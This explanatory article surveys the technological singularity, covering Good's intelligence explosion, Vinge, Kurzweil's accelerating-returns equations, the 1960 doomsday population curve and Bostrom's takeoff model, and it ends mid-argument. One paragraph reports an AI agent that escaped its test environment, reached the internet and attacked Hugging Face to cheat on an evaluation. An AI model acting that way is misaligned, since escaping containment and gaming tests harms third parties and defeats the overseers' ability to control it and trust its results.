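# The Technological Singularity: Self-Improving AI, Learning Without Human Teaching, and Whether the Transition Can Be Predicted

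## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity, usually called "the singularity", is a hypothetical transition in which machines more intelligent than people take over the work of improving technology, including themselves, and change becomes too fast for people to follow. In the best-known version, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and the process continues without people. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and the name, in its present sense, to the early 1980s. For decades, interest in the idea came mostly from science fiction writers, futurists and a small number of philosophers and computer scientists. Since 2025, the heads of some of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) companies have used the term to describe the present.

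In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a well-defined value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations break down. When applied to history, the word is a metaphor. An equation for technological growth may well have a singularity at some future date, but that is a property of the equation, and probably means the equation will no longer describe the world by then.

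### Where the idea came from

After John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memorial article that was published the following year. In the draft, Ulam (1957) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technology and the human way of life changing ever faster, as if history were approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form people know. Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, which is Ulam's paraphrase rather than a quotation. It comes directly after a remark about whether people will go on valuing abstract science, and it does not mention thinking machines.

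Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, thought in 1951 that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was more specific about how this would happen. In a talk at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) argued that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1962), in *The Scientist Speculates*, described the main problem as building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby to cost many times more, and a "baby Newton" only a few per cent more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it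 to design a larger and far more economical one.

The most often quoted version is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought the survival of humanity depended on building one early.

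Good's definition alone does not support his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. A machine that designs better than people do can improve on what people have made, but it may not be able to improve on itself, and each improvement may be smaller than the last. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before it, the total gain never exceeds two units, however many redesigns follow.

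Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its name. The entry for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has Vinge's own recollection of first using "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. A short piece for the magazine *Omni* followed in January 1983. In it Vinge compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, and wrote that once people had created intelligences greater than their own, the world would pass far beyond their understanding. (Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists the piece as a "first in-print fling at the Singularity".)

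The longer statement is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years and described its arrival as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The paper names four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Only the first is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge also distinguished this idea from that of von Neumann, who seemed to have had normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

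### How present AI systems work

Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. An AI *model* is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, at every step. Large models have many billions of weights. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, takes in text and gives a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

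*Training* means setting the weights, which start out random. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts every weight a little in the better direction. It repeats this for an enormous number of examples. No programmer writes the model's skills by hand, so developers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do.

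The first stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word in passages of text. The next word in the text is the right answer, so nobody needs to label anything, but the model is still learning mostly from what people wrote. *Reinforcement learning* usually comes later. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passed its tests or a player won the game. With an automatic check, nobody has to show the model how to do the task, but somebody still has to decide what counts as success.

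A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, which lets developers compare models. It stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right.

An *AI agent* is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model outputs an action, such as a command to run or a page to open. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. In July 2026 the University of Sydney published a rebuttal of singularity talk, which used this design to argue that the goal sits outside the model and that nothing happens if someone removes the loop and the prompt. That is right about the task an agent is working on, but it does not settle whether training can also leave a model with lasting tendencies that work like aims.

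The same article also points out that a model does not edit its own weights as it runs. AI systems help to improve AI by producing training data, adjusting prompts or writing code, within a process that people started. "Self-improving AI" is therefore a slightly misleading phrase for what exists now, because a model helps to build a different model, its successor. *Recursive self-improvement* is this process repeated, with each generation helping to build the next. In its full form, it would need little or no human help.

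### The word in 2025 and 2026

A June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, brought the singularity into the AI industry's everyday talk. Altman opened the essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, by announcing that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing inside it can escape. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

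The rest of the essay is surprisingly calm. Altman expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and expected each new wonder to quickly become routine. He described several self-reinforcing loops that drive change. Researchers use AI to do AI research faster, the money AI earns pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build more robots. Altman granted that the research loop was not the same as a system rewriting its own code autonomously, but called it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

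Altman also wrote that exponential progress looks vertical to someone facing forward and flat to someone facing back, but is "one smooth curve". This fits a quantity that doubles every year. At any date, it will rise over the next year by its full current amount, and it rose over the past year by half that much. These proportions are the same at every date, so the curve has no special point that could be the event horizon in Altman's opening line. An exponential also doesn't reach infinity at any finite date.

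People have used the term just as loosely since then. In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). By December he was saying that humanity stood "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Within eighteen months he had described us as past the edge of the singularity, inside it, and not quite there yet. Elon Musk agreed in July that it had come. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said we are in its "foothills", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers to speak of "the AI exponential" (Axios, 2026, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*). Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October, and in *Import AI 477* (2026) he called it evident that the early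 stages had begun.

People who disagree with them often apply different tests. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to try to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the singularity, because the system had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down. In August, Axios used full recursive self-improvement as its test and reported that the industry had not reached it, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. A system could cross the threshold for independence or the one for self-improvement first, and as Sanders noted, nobody has agreed on a measurable threshold.

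### Three separate claims

Much of the confusion about the singularity comes from using one word for three claims: that technological change keeps accelerating, that self-improving machines will cause a sudden jump in intelligence, and that beyond some point nobody can foresee the future. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that the different definitions conflict and do not add up to a single stronger case. It is easy to find positions that include one claim without the others.

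Altman's 2025 essay is a fair example of a view of the singularity based almost entirely on acceleration. It describes progress that keeps getting faster, without a sudden jump. It predicts systems that find novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots working in the physical world in 2027. Altman admitted that the discoveries of 2035 were hard to imagine, but he expected living through the change to feel "impressive but manageable". Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the word famous, also trusts the trend enough to name a year, 2045.

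Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on an accelerating trend. It needs one machine good enough to design a better one, so an economist who thinks ordinary innovation has been slowing for decades could accept every step. That economist could also think the outcome partly foreseeable. Good would not guess what principles the later machines would devise, but he did say in 1959 that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. That advice would be pointless if nobody could foresee anything about what would happen after the explosion.

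The claim that the future becomes unforeseeable also does not depend on the other two. Vinge held all three, but his reason for this one was that new ideas would no longer come from us, which has nothing to do with speed. A biologist might expect genetics to produce, slowly, over several centuries, a few people as far above us as we are above dogs. Without expecting acceleration or a self-improving machine, the biologist could still conclude that we cannot predict what those people will do.

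Altman has since moved towards this last claim. In the December 2026 interview that Sanders reported, he said it was hard to have strong intuitions about models much smarter than people, and he wanted governments to limit how intelligent models may become so that people could still predict the future well. Others still make Good's claim and use his phrase. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

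Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to another. A chart of computer power rising for a century supports acceleration but doesn't show whether a machine can improve itself. If forecasters turn out to be bad at predicting AI, that counts against foresight but doesn't make a jump more or less likely.

Good's argument leaves open the largest question, which is whether each round of redesign would bring on the next one sooner or improvement would slow down as the easy gains run out. Popular accounts of the singularity raise two more. The first is whether AI can learn without being taught. Sanders, for instance, describes recursive self-improvement as including the learning of new concepts without human input, which is nearly the opposite of pretraining on human writing. The second is whether an AI system can be aware of itself, and what would count as a sign of it. Vinge wrote of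 computers that "wake up" and of self-aware machines, but Good's definition requires only performance, so an explosion of Good's kind could happen among machines with no awareness. A final question is whether anyone can predict any of this, since Vinge expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who cause it.

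## Historical trends and Kurzweil's account

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of text and speech recognition systems, did more than anyone else to spread the idea that the date of the singularity can be predicted from past trends. He thinks technology has been speeding up for as long as it has existed, and regularly enough to extrapolate. He made the case in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), expanded it into a bestselling book four years later, and published a sequel in 2024.

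### The law of accelerating returns

The law is a claim about evolutionary processes, which Kurzweil takes to include both biological evolution and technology. Each stage produces better methods, which help produce the next stage in less time. For instance, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. This loop alone gives exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. In a second loop, people spend more on developing a technology as it gets cheaper and more useful. Kurzweil thinks this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth.

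Kurzweil accepts that any single method eventually reaches a limit. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off, following a curve shaped like a stretched S. But he expects engineers to move to a new method as the old one nears its limit, so that successive S-curves form one rising curve.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. The machines belong to five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. On the chart's logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth would make a straight line, but Kurzweil's points curve upwards.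 Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

The chart is the best part of the case because it has units, and anyone can look up what a machine cost and how fast it ran. Kurzweil's broader claim, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, has no such units. He calculated from it that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure requires counting each decade at the rate reached by its end: ten years at double speed, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is closer to 15,000. Either number would be hard to check, since we don't know how to measure a "year of progress".

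### The equations

The 2001 essay includes a small model of why computing should behave like this. V is computing power per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is how fast W grows, and the c's are constants. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to how much there already is, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting amount. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

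To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially by itself: N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing that people pay for, which is N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. Adding up that rate over time gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

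which is an exponential inside an exponential. The solution in the 2001 essay is different. It raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t, which amounts to a constant to the power t². The growth rate of that expression rises only in a straight line. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book, solved the same model as a true double exponential.

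The slip does not affect his forecasts, because the curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines was a true double exponential all along:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Working this out for several years gives the following.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
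| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2.3 × 10⁵⁸ | 4 months |

The value in the last row is finite, though absurd as a forecast, and so is the value for every later year. For a curve to reach infinity at a definite date, its doubling times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. For example, if the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Kurzweil's doubling times shrink much more slowly than that. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same distinction for AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), showing that double exponential growth has no mathematical singularity, whereas growth at a rate proportional to capability raised to any power above 1 does.

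Kurzweil points out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that even in the modest-looking equation dW/dt = W², W goes to infinity at a fixed time. He set such equations aside because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential. His singularity is therefore a stretch of the curve too steep for unaided people to follow, and where it begins is a matter of judgement.

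The model also depends heavily on the assumption that spending, N, keeps growing, and the equations include no reason why it should. If N levelled off, the growth rate of W would stop rising and the model would reduce to ordinary exponential growth.

### 2029, 2045 and the merger with machines

In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 an AI would pass a Turing test, meaning that it could converse by text without anyone telling it from a person. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules he considers much harder than the usual ones. He treats the test as the mark of human-level AI, and expects that a machine would have to hide how far it exceeded people in most fields in order to pass.

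Kurzweil's second date, 2045, is for the singularity itself, and he based it mostly on hardware projections. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument, starting from his estimate that $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He puts one human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and all of humanity at 10²⁶. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines will roughly match the capacity of all human brains. He did not think this was enough for a singularity. He chose 2045 because he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which would give a year's new machines a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

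Nothing in the equations sets the threshold at a billion times rather than a thousand or a trillion. Growth on Kurzweil's fitted curve is so fast that changing the threshold by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only about seven years. A mistake about the growth rate would matter much more.

Good and Vinge pictured machines overtaking people, but Kurzweil expects people to become partly machine. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) described the singularity as the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology, after which there would be no distinction between human and machine. In a selection of essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) imagined "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells, travelling through the brain's capillaries and communicating with its neurons. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) expects people in the 2030s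 to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to the cloud, where data centres would provide extra neurons. He expects this to have expanded their minds by a factor of many millions by 2045.

Because Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, he worries less than Vinge that the future will become incomprehensible. If the new intelligence is ours, our ability to understand it will grow with it. But the merger does not follow from the computing chart. Computing could keep getting cheaper exactly as Kurzweil predicts while brain implants remained rare medical devices, and the machines would then improve without making people more intelligent.

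### The population curve that was due to reach infinity in 2026

Before Kurzweil, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted an accelerating curve to historical world population and extended it to Friday, 13 November 2026. Theirs is one of the few singularity forecasts whose date has already passed.

Biologists often assume that growth slows as a population becomes crowded, since its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that people might be different. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature, and its growth rate might rise with its size. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve that follows from this assumption:

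N = (1.79 × 10¹¹)/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, with population inversely proportional to the time left before 2026.87. Population doubles each time the remaining time halves. Unlike Kurzweil's curve, this one goes to infinity on a definite date.

The fit was impressive, with a typical error of about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years. The paper also calculated how closely earlier people could have predicted doomsday from the evidence of their own time: Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking errors must have made the forecast look increasingly accurate.

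In October 2026, TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put world population at about 8.3 billion. The 1960 paper's formula already gives nearly 27 billion for the start of 2020. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. By then, the population had doubled once since 1960, almost when the formula predicted.

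The growth rate had diverged from the curve much earlier. To stay on the hyperbola, population had to grow by 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.9 per cent in 1993 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, which was ahead of the curve, and then fell. The earlier faster growth kept total population close to the forecast for about another twenty-five years, so a chart of the total would not have shown that the process behind the forecast had already changed.

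The paper predicted that food production would keep up, and on the whole it did. But the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the paper had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

It would be unfair to treat the paper as a failed prophecy. Its fit had an error of plus or minus five and a half years, so it could not identify a day, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Luis Rocha, a complex systems researcher who discussed the paper with him, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the equation was a tongue-in-cheek way of urging action on population growth. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to just above two children. Birth rates later fell in most of the world without such a mechanism.

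### Kremer's explanation

A curve that fits for two thousand years probably has a real cause. The economist Michael Kremer proposed one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Everyone can use an idea once one person has had it, so if each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's argument that population in poor societies grows until living standards fall back to subsistence. Better technology then increases the number of people rather than their incomes, and the larger population improves technology faster. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population, which gives dN/dt = gN², where g is a constant. The solution is von Foerster's hyperbola with an exponent of exactly 1.

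Kremer compared the model with population estimates going back a million years. According to Ord's summary, growth rates rose substantially over that time and were roughly proportional to population size.

Kremer also ran a test that did not depend on fitting a single curve. When the ice sheets melted at the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have progressed further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. The results roughly matched this prediction. The Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals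 as well as size. Still, I find this more persuasive than the long curve, because it tests the mechanism directly.

Kremer's model also allows for the slowdown. Once people become rich enough, they have fewer children as their incomes rise, so better technology stops producing more people and the feedback loop breaks. Machines that could do research might restore the loop, because a society can use its wealth to build machines much faster than it can raise children to adulthood. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, noted a month before von Foerster's date that hyperbolic growth had returned "as a hypothesis about software".

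### Modis on milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also used a chart of milestones, from the first cells to the personal computer, in which the gaps between them keep shrinking. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had collected much of the data, became one of its main critics. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he objected that someone has to decide what counts as a milestone.

That decision can create the pattern by itself. Suppose a historian remembers recent events in more detail, and lists turning points 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago. The gaps halve each time and seem to converge on the present. A historian with the same habit in 1700 would have seen a similar convergence on 1700. Kurzweil replied that he had combined fifteen lists from different sources, including an encyclopaedia and a natural history museum, and that they all showed acceleration. This answers the charge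 that he picked the events himself, but people who compile such lists may well share a bias towards the recent past.

*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly objects that Kurzweil does not mention the many technologies that have violated the law. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s.

Modis's other objection was that natural growth follows S-curves, not exponentials. The two are almost impossible to tell apart early on. When a standard logistic S-curve has reached 1 per cent of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 1 per cent below that of a pure exponential. Kurzweil said growth becomes explosive at the "knee" of the curve, but Modis thought there might be only another hundredfold increase after that point.

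Kurzweil's general answer to such objections is the chain of S-curves. He argued that computing had already changed technologies four times, and that the physical limits of matter and energy would not matter this century. The four changes are good evidence that the trend can continue after one technology reaches its limit. But data from before growth slows cannot show whether the whole chain is itself the lower half of a larger S-curve.

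### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because human-level AI also needs software, and writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of how human thinking works. They expected that understanding to come slowly, because the more researchers learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. They called this the "complexity brake".

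Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the design of the brain cannot be hopelessly complex, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only part of it concerns the brain. He attributed much of the brain's apparent complexity to the same patterns repeated many times. The genome's size limits the length of the instructions, but short instructions can be very hard to understand. Researchers finished reading the genome long ago and are still working out what most of it does.

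In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil called copying the brain's design the "most compelling scenario" for producing intelligent software. Allen and Greaves were largely right that neuroscience would not make this possible quickly, but language model developers mostly avoided the problem by training large networks on human writing, which did not require a theory of human thought. This approach is closer to another suggestion in Kurzweil's essay, that computers would one day read all the world's literature. The complexity brake could still apply to AI research itself, if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

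### Computing since 2001

The curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001 implies that the amount of computing a dollar buys would grow about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. *The Singularity is Nearer* reports growth of about 11,200 times since his 2005 book came out, roughly a twentieth of that. This is still enormous growth, and it continued while many people expected Moore's law to fail. Kurzweil now gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, compared with one year in 2001, and describes the long-run trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart. The prediction of exponential growth has held up well, but doubling times have not kept getting shorter as the 2001 curve implied they would.

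This affects Kurzweil's date of 2045. His original calculation needed computing per dollar to rise a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which means doubling every five or six months. At sixteen months per doubling, the same rise would take about forty years. He has still kept the date and says we are on schedule. Better algorithms or higher spending could make up the difference, but the date would then no longer depend on the price of computing.

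Spending has driven much of the recent growth. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019, while their hardware cost and power use had doubled every year. Those rates imply that performance per dollar rose by only about a quarter each year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. Spending on AI hardware was still rising steeply in 2026, much as Kurzweil's second loop would suggest, but this loop has a limit, because the leading system would cost about $7 trillion by 2035 if its cost kept doubling every year.

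## Bostrom's account and the argument for an intelligence explosion

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, also expects machines to overtake people. His argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what happens once machines can do the work of improving machines. He describes a trend in economic growth but puts little weight on it. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that the economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in industrial society. Another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks.

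Bostrom also dropped the word "singularity", complaining that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired utopian overtones. He used "intelligence explosion" for the process that Good described and "superintelligence" for its result.

### Superintelligence and the routes to it

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much better than the best human minds in nearly every field, including science, wisdom and social skills. The definition covers only performance, so a superintelligence might or might not be conscious, and it could run on a computer, a network or laboratory-grown brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual could, they lack some ordinary human abilities. For example, nobody can have a conversation with the scientific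 community. The definition in his 2014 book is similar but leaves more room for groups, since one of the book's three forms of superintelligence is a collective of many lesser minds. The other two are a mind like ours that runs much faster and a mind that thinks better.

The book discusses five routes to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer), biological improvement of the brain, implants that connect brains to computers, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom thought machines had much more room to improve than brains.

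In 1998 Bostrom's method was closer to Kurzweil's. He multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by comparing the retina with computer vision programs. Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

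The hardware forecasts were about right, but fast hardware did not produce intelligence. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He had also written that backpropagation, the method of tracing an error back to each weight in a neural network, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train the largest models.

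### Takeoff and recalcitrance

Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that might pass "Humanville Station" without slowing down. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to this part of his book, lists his three speeds for the takeoff once AI reaches human level. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A slow takeoff would give governments time to pass laws and test safeguards, while a fast one might be over before most people had heard of it. Bostrom thought a moderate or fast takeoff much more likely than a slow one.

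His reasoning uses a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

or dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, whether from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence.

For example, take a system that has just begun to contribute as much to its own improvement as everyone outside it does, and call its intelligence, I, at that point 1. Suppose outside effort stays constant from then on, while the system's contribution rises in proportion to its intelligence. Total effort is then O = c(1 + I). Let c be 0.0385 a month, the growth rate of something that doubles every 18 months.

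If recalcitrance stays constant at 1, then dI/dt = c(1 + I), and after t months

I = 2 × 2^(t/18) − 1

If recalcitrance instead falls as the system improves, so that R = 1/I, then dI/dt = cI(1 + I), and

I = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

| Months | Intelligence, recalcitrance constant | Intelligence, recalcitrance falling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
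| 17 | 2.8 | 25 |
| 18 | 3 | no finite value |

The two systems are hard to tell apart for the first six months. With constant recalcitrance, growth settles to a doubling every 18 months, and a thousandfold gain takes about thirteen and a half years. With falling recalcitrance, the system doubles in 7.5 months and goes to infinity at 18 months, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's (2024) account of Bostrom's model in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A real system would reach some limit before then.

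Constant recalcitrance still gives exponential growth, which need not be explosive. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. Researchers might be missing only one insight, and progress might be rapid once somebody had it. A machine that had just learned to read well could absorb a whole library, and its owners could move it onto far more hardware. A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would probably have used up these easy gains before reaching human level. This is roughly what happened with language models. They took in much of the internet while still poor at reasoning, and developers were already spending heavily on hardware.

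### How Bostrom differs from Kurzweil

Kurzweil expects people to add computing to their own brains, so that human intelligence rises along with the machines'. Bostrom considered brain implants one of the less promising routes to superintelligence and thought a separate machine more likely. If takeoff lasted only days or months, the project that built the machine might get too far ahead for any rival to catch up. That would be a sharp break in history, whereas Kurzweil expects rapid but continuous change.

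They also treat dates differently. Kurzweil still names 2029 and 2045. Bostrom's 1998 paper outlined a case for superintelligence by 2033, but in a 2008 postscript he said that one could also outline a case against it, and that he put the probability below 50 per cent. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) wrote that human-level AI might take decades or centuries, but that the step beyond it would probably be much quicker. In the later book, he makes fun of forecasters who always put AI about two decades away, which is soon enough to get attention but late enough to allow for unknown breakthroughs. Since his argument starts from the first machine that can improve machines, it does not depend on whether that machine arrives in 2030 or 2130.

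The difference people notice most between Kurzweil and Bostrom is their mood. Kurzweil has written that the singularity will reverse ageing, end hunger and poverty, and make even death a solvable problem. Bostrom feared that a very intelligent machine could have goals with no place for people. He compared humanity to children playing with a bomb, an image that The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) repeated.

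However, he never denied the benefits, and he has since written more about them. His 2024 book *Deep Utopia* asks what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. Bostrom still thinks superintelligence is dangerous, but he no longer treats delay as obviously safer. In a 2026 working paper on when to build it, he compared doing so to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He concluded that people living today might reasonably accept a considerable risk of catastrophe, and that it could make sense to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

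### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with separate steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. In slightly shortened form, the argument is:

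1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

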